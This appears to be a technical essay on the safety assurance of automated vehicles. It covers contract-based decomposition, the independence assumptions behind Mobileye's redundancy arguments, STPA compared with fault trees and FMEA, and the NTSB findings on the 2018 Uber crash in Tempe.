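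Leveson is right that examining components one at a time will not find a hazard like this. But engineers can find it with the contract check, a compositional method that lets them examine the two components together on paper before anyone builds the car. Such cases therefore refute only the weak form of the compositional argument and do not prove that safety cannot be decomposed.

The check would have missed the problem if one document had specified "gap error at most 1 metre" and the other "gap error at most 2 metres", with no mention of timing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces do not preserve the meanings on which the contracts depend.

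The contract can also bound the wrong quantity. Researchers at Mobileye, a developer of driver assistance and self-driving systems, give an example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, and its sensing system misplaces that vehicle by 5 metres, less than 3.5 per cent of the distance. If the error is sideways, the system may place the vehicle at the side of the road when it is blocking the lane. The car may then not brake, although it should be braking at 3 metres per second squared or more. The researchers therefore measure position relative to the lane, because the lane determines what the planner should do.

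The arithmetic does not cover every failure. If perception never detects the truck, it reports no gap, so there is no measurement error to bound. If fog increases the measurement error to 3 metres, or another program on the same processor increases the delay to half a second, the proof is still valid but one of its premises is false. The check also does not show that stopping was the right goal, which it may not be if another truck is close behind.

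### Two channels and the multiplication rule

A chain of contracts does not require the components to fail independently. If perception breaks its contract in at most one hour in a million and the brakes break theirs in at most one hour in ten million, at least one of them breaks its contract in at most 1.1 hours in a million, however the failures are linked. Adding the probabilities never underestimates the chance that at least one component fails. Redundancy arguments multiply the probabilities, which gives much smaller numbers but requires knowing how the failures are related.

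Mobileye has published the best-known argument of this kind for driverless cars. It divides the task into a perception system and a driving policy, the rules for choosing manoeuvres. Mobileye offers a proof that the car will never cause an accident under this policy if perception is correct, and it uses statistics to support the perception system. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings. The company has built development cars that can drive on either channel alone. The common arrangement instead combines data from complementary sensors in a single model.

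According to Mobileye, the separation increases independence in the sense that the probability that both channels miss a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives an example in which each channel fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million hours. Engineers can measure a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours with a modest fleet, whereas directly demonstrating the combined rate would take hundreds of millions of hours.

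(The product of two times is not a time, so the calculation needs a convention. It works if each hour counts as one trial and a joint failure means that both channels fail in the same hour. This is too pessimistic for failures that last a fraction of a second, and too optimistic for a fault that persists unnoticed for days.)

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Shared failures then occur at a rate of 1 per cent of 1 in 10,000, or one hour in a million. The independent failures add about one in 100 million, which hardly changes the total. With failure probability p and shared fraction β, the probability of joint failure is

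βp + (1 − β)²p².

The first term dominates unless β is about as small as p. Most of the benefit remains only if no more than about one failure in 10,000 is shared. If engineers make each channel ten times as reliable but β stays the same, the independent term falls a hundredfold and the shared term only tenfold.

Mobileye's researchers allowed for some dependence between subsystems. In their 2017 analysis, three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each fails with probability p, any two fail together with probability at most cp², where c = 1 if they are fully independent. Three pairs can fail, and each pair can either miss a danger or report one that isn't there, so the probability of a dangerous mistake is at most 6cp². With c = 1 and a target of one mistake in a billion hours, each subsystem may fail about once in 77,000 hours. The researchers therefore say that about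 100,000 examples suffice instead of a billion.

The bound is correct, but its usefulness depends on c. If 1 per cent of a subsystem's failures also affect any given partner, c equals 0.01/p, which grows as the subsystems improve. To meet the same target under this bound, each subsystem could then fail only once in 60 million hours, and most of the saving would disappear.

### Do perception channels fail independently?

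The 2017 paper argues from physics that different sensors make different kinds of mistake. Radar copes well with bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a vote can still filter out their mistakes because cameras tend to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. The paper adds that false alarms in heavy fog would make the car drive slowly, which reduces the danger of an emergency stop.

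This is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures than between two cameras, but it doesn't show that the shared fraction is as low as one in 10,000. Both channels may depend on the same clock, power supply or map, just as Rushby's two controllers depend on a common input. Both may also be less reliable in the same situations.

Situations that are hard for both channels make their failures dependent, even if the channels have no physical connection. Suppose one hour in a hundred is foggy, and each channel fails in one foggy hour in 200 and one clear hour in 20,000, or about one hour in 10,000 overall. Even if the two fail independently within fog and within clear weather, they fail together about once in 4 million hours. This is about 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates, because the failures cluster in the fog.

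Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten letters and measured the correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they always err together. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71. At the accuracy those networks reached, when one misread a letter, the other also misread it nearly three times in four. Separate training data lowered the correlation to about 0.58, while different network designs made almost no difference. Penalizing shared mistakes during training lowered the correlation below 0.3, but accuracy fell from over 91 per cent to about 72 per cent.

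Giving each of five networks a different view of a three-dimensional digit helped more, with an average correlation of about 0.25. The experiments used toy images and simple networks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Although the results are weak evidence about Mobileye's shared fraction, they are much better evidence that engineers cannot assume separately trained networks are independent.

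Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how dependence between networks affects the amount of testing needed. In their most favourable case, showing directly that perception is safe enough takes 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two independent networks would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 raises it to at least 15 billion. Proving statistically that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as redundancy was supposed to save, because counting events that happen once in 100 million hours requires a very long period of observation.

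Engineers can also look for shared causes in other ways, such as testing both channels together in fog, in low sun and with dirty sensors. BMW's framework does something like this. Werling and colleagues start with a made-up example in which three sensors each face 1,000 pedestrians. The first sensor misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Assuming the sensors fail independently, they estimate a failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Estimating this from tests of the complete system would require about 100 times as much data.

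They then drop the assumption. Their experiments show that sensor performance depends strongly on the scenario, so they estimate it separately for each sensor and scenario, such as a stationary object partly blocking the lane. Within a scenario, they look for factors that affect several channels, including weak ones. They also account for dependence beyond perception. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so a model that treats visibility and grip as unrelated underestimates the risk. A simulation combines all these factors into an estimate for the whole car.

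This is a serious compositional argument, and the car it supported gained regulatory approval. But the car drove itself only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where engineers can list the scenarios and influences far more completely than in a city.

Multiplying the channels' failure rates leaves out two further problems with redundancy. First, the system needs logic to compare the channels and choose which to follow, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this voting and handover logic introduces its own failure modes. Second, updating one channel can change how often both fail together. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, the company can validate an update to one channel on a much smaller data set. That is true for the channel's own failure rate, but the fraction of failures the channels share depends on both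 of them, and a retrained camera network may start missing the same objects as the lidar without becoming less accurate.

In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) consider a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers necessary but not sufficient. They add a separate requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk.

### Conditions for a valid inference

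An inference from parts to whole is therefore valid under four conditions:

1. The system properties are complete, so that a car that has all of them is acceptably safe.
2. Engineers have discharged every assumption, meaning that they have shown it to follow from another component's guarantee or from an established fact about the operational design domain.
3. They know how failures depend on one another wherever the argument multiplies probabilities.
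4. The components influence one another only along paths that the model includes.

Conventional engineering can violate any of these. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a Level 4 sensor layout met every requirement for the car as a whole but failed in six cases when the analysis examined each direction separately. The worst was measuring the relative speed of objects ahead after a radar failure in urban fog. The list of system properties was incomplete because it did not specify where around the car each capability had to be available.

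The second condition is hardest to meet with learned components. A contract for a brake controller can cover every command within a range. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre along the road, and say that no current perception system can meet it with certainty. However much engineers improve the system, some new combination of circumstances will violate the requirement. They can measure how often the system meets it, but that frequency holds only for the test data and similar situations.

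An average frequency of correct perception is a weak guarantee because the planner operates in particular conditions, where the frequency may be much lower. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give an average of about 73 per cent, which is far from the accuracy in either condition.

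Watson and colleagues build a separate statistical model of perception for each lighting condition and combine it with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. For each stretch of taxiing, they calculate the probability of an error, such as straying too far from the centreline, and the probability of ending in each other state. The error probability for two successive stretches is the probability of an error in the first, plus the sum, over every state the aircraft could reach without error, of the probability of reaching that state times the probability of an error from there. This calculation does not assume that the stretches are independent, because it carries the aircraft's state from one to the next. They also derive a bound that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches, and apply the method to a simulated small racing car with lidar.

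The method works for networks of any size, since it needs only their outputs on recorded data. It assumes that experts can list the relevant conditions and that the data represent each of them. It also makes the strong assumption that the probability of each perception result depends only on the current state and condition, not on earlier results. For a detector with 99 per cent recall, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive frames is 1 in 10²⁰ if the misses are independent, but 1 in 100 if the detector always misses the same people.

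A similar assumption affects how companies collect test data. Mobileye's 2017 paper proposes to evaluate sensing on recordings of human drivers, although it concedes that recordings of the automated car would seem more suitable. It argues that any reasonable driving policy changes the distribution of situations only slightly. That may be true, but the guarantee about perception then depends on an assumption about the planner, which engineers need to verify like any other.

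Another approach is to avoid relying on the learned component for safety. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a learned layer drives the car, while a separate safety layer detects obstacles from lidar data with a method that engineers can verify, and can override the learned layer. The guarantee covers the obstacles that this method can detect. It also depends on the fourth condition, since the paper proves that feeding the learned layer's outputs into the safety layer's detector would violate the guarantee. The design prohibits this, but it lets learned lane detection influence how critical each detected obstacle is considered to be. This allows less cautious driving but marginally increases the risk if all the inputs to the learned layer fail.

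Contracts could be most useful in practice when developers retrain a network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that developers need not verify the whole system again if the new component satisfies the same contracts and interface obligations. For a learned detector, those contracts must be much more detailed than an accuracy figure, with separate limits for darkness, rain and persistent misses. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, caution that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can significantly change its behaviour and make earlier evidence unrepresentative. They reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found several promising ones, but none that could fully replace it.

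## How STPA finds hazards in interactions

A contract check covers only the conditions someone has written down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding conditions that were left out. Analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent, map who or what controls the system, and ask how each command could lead to an accident, including when every part works as specified.

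### Accidents as inadequate control

STPA is based on a model of how accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Leveson and Thomas contrast STAMP with the older view that an accident is a chain of failures. In their example, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and the fragments injure people. Engineers can break this chain at any link, for instance by using thicker metal or putting a barrier around the tank. The chain view works less well for the thrust reversers that stayed locked on a wet runway, because no part of the aircraft had failed.

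In STAMP, accidents happen because the system does not enforce a constraint that safety depends on. One such constraint is the minimum distance between aircraft, which air traffic controllers enforce. "Control" here includes backup parts, maintenance procedures, regulation and even insurance. Component failures still count as causes, but they are only one way that control can fail.

A controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) lists three parts of this model: the current state of the controlled thing, the desired state, and the ways the state can change. If the model is wrong, a controller that is working correctly can still issue a dangerous command. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the engines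 because its process model wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground.

Analysts can describe almost any accident as inadequate control of something, so it is hard to imagine one that would refute STAMP. A better test is whether analysts who start from STAMP find hazards that others miss.

### Losses and hazards

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a vehicle stopped in its lane. The analysis below follows the four steps that Leveson and Thomas apply to an aircraft's wheel brakes.

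The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. The people with a stake in the system choose the losses they want to prevent, here death or injury (L-1) and damage to vehicles (L-2). The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to them. One is enough for this example:

H-1: The car is too close to another vehicle for their relative speed [L-1, L-2].

The brackets link the hazard to its losses. The list doesn't name components, such as the brakes, because naming them this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, even for a large system.

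Analysts invert the hazard to get a constraint on the whole car, so the car must keep enough distance from other vehicles for their relative speed. They can add a second constraint that if the car does get too close, the system must detect this and act to prevent or soften the collision. Neither constraint specifies a particular sensor or braking system, so designers can still choose these.

### Who controls the brakes

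In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The driving software sends a braking command to the brake system, which slows the wheels. Sensors send back the wheel speeds and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The company that operates the car is above the software and decides where the car may drive. Any remote staff who advise the software are also above it.

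The analysts use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The driving software is responsible for stopping behind stationary vehicles, so its process model must include their positions and the car's own speed. It is also responsible for holding the car still afterwards, so it must detect when the car has stopped. In this design, it uses the wheel speeds to do this.

Drawing the control structure can immediately reveal problems, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same brakes with no way to detect the conflict. An arrow shows only that a command has a path, so analysts do not assume that the command will arrive or that the receiver will carry it out.

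### Four ways a braking command can be unsafe

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types. On a dry road, the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and needs about 29 metres to stop, which gives the following examples:

| Type | Unsafe control action, each leading to H-1 |
|---|---|
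| Not given | The software does not command braking when a vehicle is standing in the car's lane 29 metres ahead. |
| Given | The software commands full braking when the lane ahead is clear and a truck is following closely. |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The software commands braking only after the gap to the stopped vehicle has fallen below 29 metres. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software eases the brakes before the car has come to a stop behind the vehicle. |

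A command that is too weak, or that brakes one side of the car more than the other, belongs to the second type. The context has to describe the real situation. "The software commands full braking because it has registered an obstacle that isn't there" mixes the unsafe action with a possible cause, and analysts don't look for causes until the next step.

### A collision in which nothing fails

The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which are explanations of how the hazard could occur. In these scenarios, either the controller issues an unsafe command, or it issues a safe one that has the wrong effect, as when the brakes grip but the tyres slide on ice.

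An aircraft example from Leveson and Thomas helps explain the last row of the table. They point out that an aircraft's wheel speed can momentarily read zero while the anti-skid system is working, and that the brake controller may then register the aircraft as stopped. A car designed the same way could have the same problem.

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The software begins braking 45 metres from the stopped vehicle. Two seconds later the car has slowed to 10 metres per second and has 15 metres left, and it needs 10 of them to stop. Its wheels then cross a slippery patch and lock for an instant before the anti-lock system releases them, and during that instant the sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero.

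Under the specification, the software switches to a light holding pressure at zero wheel speed, since a stationary car needs little braking. Deceleration falls to 1 metre per second squared, and the software takes a second to detect that the wheels are turning again and restore full braking. The car covers 9.5 metres in that second. It is then travelling at 9 metres per second and needs 8.1 metres to stop, but only 5.5 metres remain, so it hits the vehicle at about 18 km/h.

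The sensors, anti-lock system, software and brakes all met their specifications. The process model was wrong because the software inferred the car's motion from that of its wheels, and the control structure had no feedback to correct the inference.

The unsafe control action gives a general constraint that the software must not ease the brakes before the car has stopped. The scenario gives a more specific one, that the software must not treat zero wheel speed as a standstill unless a measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as one from an inertial sensor, confirms it. Because each constraint links back through the scenario to the hazard and the losses, an engineer who later wants to remove the inertial sensor to save money can see which collision it is meant to prevent. The constraint can also go into a contract between the sensor and software teams, who may never have discussed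 what "stopped" means.

### Fault trees and failure modes

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. Analysts start with an unwanted event and work down to its causes, joining them with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. For this car, "braking is too weak" might have three causes: the brake actuator fails, the computer loses power, or the main and backup sensors both fail. Analysts can then identify the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event and, if they know the failure rates, calculate its probability.

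None of these combinations describes the collision on the wet road, because none of the failures occurred. An analyst could add "software wrongly registers a standstill" to the tree, but would have to think of it unprompted. Thomas argues that fault trees provide no systematic way to identify the causes at each level. He adds that analysts often leave software out, or put it in a single box labelled "software failure" without analysing it further.

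Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from the components up. For each component, the analysts list how it can fail, why, and what would follow. One row for this car might describe a wheel speed sensor that reports zero while the wheel is turning, because of a broken wire, which makes the brakes ease too soon. This is very close to the loss scenario. Adding an inertial sensor in response would have prevented the collision too, but a more reliable wheel sensor would not have helped, because in that scenario the sensor's reading was correct.

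FMEA can also cover software errors. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied it to a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores. A software defect that stops the driver from taking over the braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as one of the measuring devices scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. STPA doesn't rank failures by probability.

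### Evidence from comparisons

Leveson and Thomas report that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they say, the analysts had not been told about an accident, and only STPA identified its cause. That would be an impressive test, but they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details, and the published comparisons support a weaker claim.

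Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods to derive software safety requirements, applying each method to a different system. The systems were a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system.

| | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
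|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest. The students still reported about a tenth more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA. But the shares in the first row add up to 100 per cent, so they show only the relative lengths of the lists. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not check the lists against an independent set of correct requirements, and a longer list may contain more trivial items. The results also come from only nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis.

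Sulaman and colleagues compared their FMEA of the collision avoidance system with an STPA of the same system and concluded that the two gave similar results. By their rough estimate, both took about the same time. They took care that the FMEA analyst did not see the STPA results beforehand. However, only one person carried out each analysis, so a difference in skill could have hidden a difference between the methods.

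Sulaman and colleagues also summarize earlier studies with more favourable results. An STPA of the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese cargo spacecraft, found all the causes in the official fault tree analysis and others involving software and system integration. An STPA of a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans produced 19 safety requirements that appeared in neither of the two official analyses. These additions are more persuasive than results from a student exercise because professionals had already analysed these real systems, although a second analysis of any kind would probably also have added something. Sulaman and colleagues caution that the people who had compared STPA with bottom-up methods such as FMEA had been involved in developing STPA.

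The claim that STPA costs less is the weakest. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that STPA, combined with its security version, could take longer than a method based on failure modes but helped to identify more hazards. Leveson and Thomas's best reply is that analysts can start STPA before a detailed design exists, when changes are cheap. Thomas adds that FMEA analysts spend effort on failures that cannot lead to a hazard. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting savings over a whole project, but these comparisons did not measure those savings.

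### Completeness and the analysts

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is plausible for the types themselves, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and if it does, only the content, timing or duration can be wrong. But there is no similarly complete list of the contexts in which a command can be unsafe. An analyst who never thinks of a truck following closely will leave out the second row of the braking table, and nothing in the table will show that it is missing.

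In an analysis at Continental, a German car parts supplier, *Missing no Interaction* (Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues, 2018) applied STPA to the lane changes of an automated motorway driving system. The analysis identified 12 hazards, 14 unsafe control actions and 41 safety requirements. The paper then compared these results with six requirements that a safety expert had found by brainstorming about hazards that arise without a malfunction. Only three of the six had a counterpart in the STPA results. The missing requirements included watching for motorcycles riding between the lanes and not changing lanes while handing control back to the driver.

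STPA also led to requirements that the expert had missed. One was that the car should not change lanes if it temporarily stops detecting the lane marking it is about to cross, because the marking might be a solid line. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the STPA covering only two traffic situations, whereas the brainstorming typically produced a new one for each requirement. They recommend listing more situations at the start of an STPA, which amounts to adding brainstorming to it.

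A requirement can cover a situation that a developer may not think of when reading it. For example, one of the STPA requirements was that the car must not request a lane change when road conditions do not allow it. This includes situations where drivers have formed a corridor to let emergency vehicles through.

The results also depend on how well the analysts follow the method. The first hazard on Continental's list is that the system did not detect other road users. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, this is a possible cause of a hazard and should not appear on the list.

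Defenders of STPA can reply that fault trees have the same weakness. Thomas describes a fault tree for a real aircraft collision avoidance system that omitted the case where an alert appears but the air traffic controller does not notice it. He argues that fault tree analysts usually work from a picture of the system in their heads, which nobody else can check. A control structure is drawn on paper, where a colleague can notice a missing arrow. Thomas has also formalized STPA mathematically so that a computer can automate part of the search for unsafe control actions. This makes it harder to overlook a combination of the conditions that analysts have listed, but they still have to supply those conditions.

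### Worst cases and probabilities

STPA considers the worst case. If easing the brakes early could cause a collision, analysts list it as an unsafe control action, however rarely that might happen. Critics object that engineers cannot prevent everything and need probabilities to decide what to fix first.

Thomas replies that a probability would mean little for many of the causes STPA is designed to find. Suppose engineers estimated a 5 per cent chance that the standstill requirement was flawed. The requirement is either flawed or not, so the figure would only reflect that they had not finished checking it. Once they know about the flaw, they should fix it. He argues that human error is not random either. Before the 2005 explosion at an oil refinery in Texas City, operators bypassed a venting system that they were required to use. Supervisors had encouraged the shortcut because it made starting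 up faster, and it had worked many times. Leveson and Thomas add that on real projects, early estimates have led people to dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even when the causes were reasonable.

This reply works for the standstill requirement, but not for a learned detector, which will always miss some pedestrians. Engineers can use STPA to identify the situations in which a miss would be dangerous, but they then have to measure how often the detector misses someone in those situations.

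STPA also leaves out what happens between a hazard and a loss. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) combine STPA with the car industry's usual risk assessment and a state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. Their model includes a state in which the car can no longer avoid the collision and acts to limit the damage. They used the combined method to generate 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction, varying in speed, road friction and time to collision.

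Strategies that included steering avoided the collision in 81 per cent of simulated cases and reduced the average remaining impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. This suggests that an analyst who looks only at the braking command for a car approaching a stopped vehicle may overlook a better response. The 81 per cent figure depends on which cases Arab and colleagues chose to simulate. They also report that their method covered 100 per cent of hazards and unsafe control actions, which can only refer to those they had identified.

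### When suppliers share the car

To draw the control structure for the braking example, the analysts had to know how the sensors, software and brakes worked. In the car industry, these often come from different companies that keep their designs secret. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 safety experts about this problem for *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, a study from Volvo Cars and the University of Gothenburg. The experts had an average of 12 years' experience in safety.

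Twelve of the 14 said that car makers and suppliers do not have full technical transparency. Twelve also said that subsystem suppliers do not receive the definition of the complete vehicle function, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. Without this information, a supplier can't identify the hazards in the first step of STPA. Eleven confirmed that suppliers see only the information relevant to their own subsystem, so they can't draw the complete control structure in the second step.

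Nouri and colleagues propose an adaptation for suppliers, called Sub-STPA. The car maker analyses the whole vehicle and derives safety requirements for each subsystem. A supplier starts from those requirements instead of losses and hazards, and draws only its own part of the control structure. In their example of a camera-based object detector, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two, and they estimate that analysing the full diagram would take about four times the effort. They showed the experts both approaches without naming them, and 11 of the 14 preferred Sub-STPA for a supplier.

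The interviews are good evidence that the problem exists, at least among experts working in Sweden. They are much weaker evidence that Sub-STPA solves it, because the experts judged a hypothetical example and nobody counted the hazards that either approach would find. Sub-STPA also loses part of what made STPA different, because the detector's supplier, like a supplier working to a contract, relies on requirements set at a higher level and cannot see how the planner will use its output. If the wheel sensors and driving software in the braking example came from two suppliers, neither could find the standstill problem alone. The car maker would have to find it, possibly without knowing exactly how the software decides that the car has stopped.

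### STPA for a learned controller

Some controllers have no separate internal components for analysts to diagram. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the result can be a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to such networks in *RL-STPA* and test the adapted method on a simulated delivery drone.

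They keep the first step, identifying losses such as injury and hazards such as flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. Instead of using a control structure, they divide the mission into phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. An unsafe control action then concerns a whole behaviour, such as the drone not swerving strongly enough to clear a tree, instead of a single command. To find loss scenarios, they run experiments with disturbances such as wind and look for patterns in the failures. They use the results in further training and then repeat the analysis.

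The drone first had to fly past a single tree, in 20 trials for each condition. It succeeded every time without wind and in a light breeze of 2.25 metres per second. The success rate fell to 95 per cent at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90 per cent of trials. Even in the calm trials with one tree, it came closer than the permitted 0.25 metres without hitting anything. The success rate does not show this hazard, so it was useful to define hazards separately from crashes.

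Senczyszyn and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, and the drone violated the minimum distance even in calm air. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

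The adaptation also changes what analysts can explain. In the braking example, they could trace the collision to one wrong inference and write a constraint that prevents it. For the drone, they could establish that it often responds with the wrong strength in wind, but not why. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. They propose further training in stronger winds, with a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but leave the results for future work.

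## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car controlled by Uber's automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It is the best-documented fatal crash of an automated test car. At first it looks similar to the made-up wet-road collision, in which every part met its specification, because the ADS reported no failure and followed its design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A technical companion to that report, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, explains the software's rules.

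The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added a lidar, eight radars and cameras. It drove itself on routes that Uber had mapped, by day or night, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the median towards the right-hand side, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

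### The last six seconds

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet from her. The lidar supplied all the later classifications.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's lane |
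| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and static |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the ADS registered an emergency but held back its response for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, but only because its route turned right at an upcoming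 junction.

### Why the predictions were wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the locations where the system had already detected it) and from a goal that depended on its class. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other", so it treated the object as static and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

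Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Each time Herzberg became "other", the software therefore predicted that she would stay where she was. Each time she became a vehicle or a bicycle again, it had no earlier positions to show that she was moving sideways, and it soon predicted that she would travel along the left lane beside the car. She was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before the impact no prediction put her in front of the car.

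A calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that the lost tracking history could have been used to predict Herzberg's path. She was about 10 feet from the edge of the median when the radar detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left lane. Given the lane widths, she had walked about 3 metres across the road, at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that point, 3.9 seconds before the impact, a straight-line projection of her movement would have shown her entering the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the system did detect her there.

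The sensors had done fairly well, detecting an object at Herzberg's position for more than five seconds. Over that period, a test of detection alone would have recorded a success, while a test of classification would have recorded a failure because the software never chose "pedestrian", which was one of the available classes.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the ADS withheld its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. It told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

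The ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began. (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that it did, but the NTSB's final report is explicit that it did not.)

If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the ADS braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe, even though impact speed strongly affects how badly a pedestrian is hurt. Campolettano, who models pedestrian injury, notes that earlier models overwhelmingly use impact speed as a key variable.

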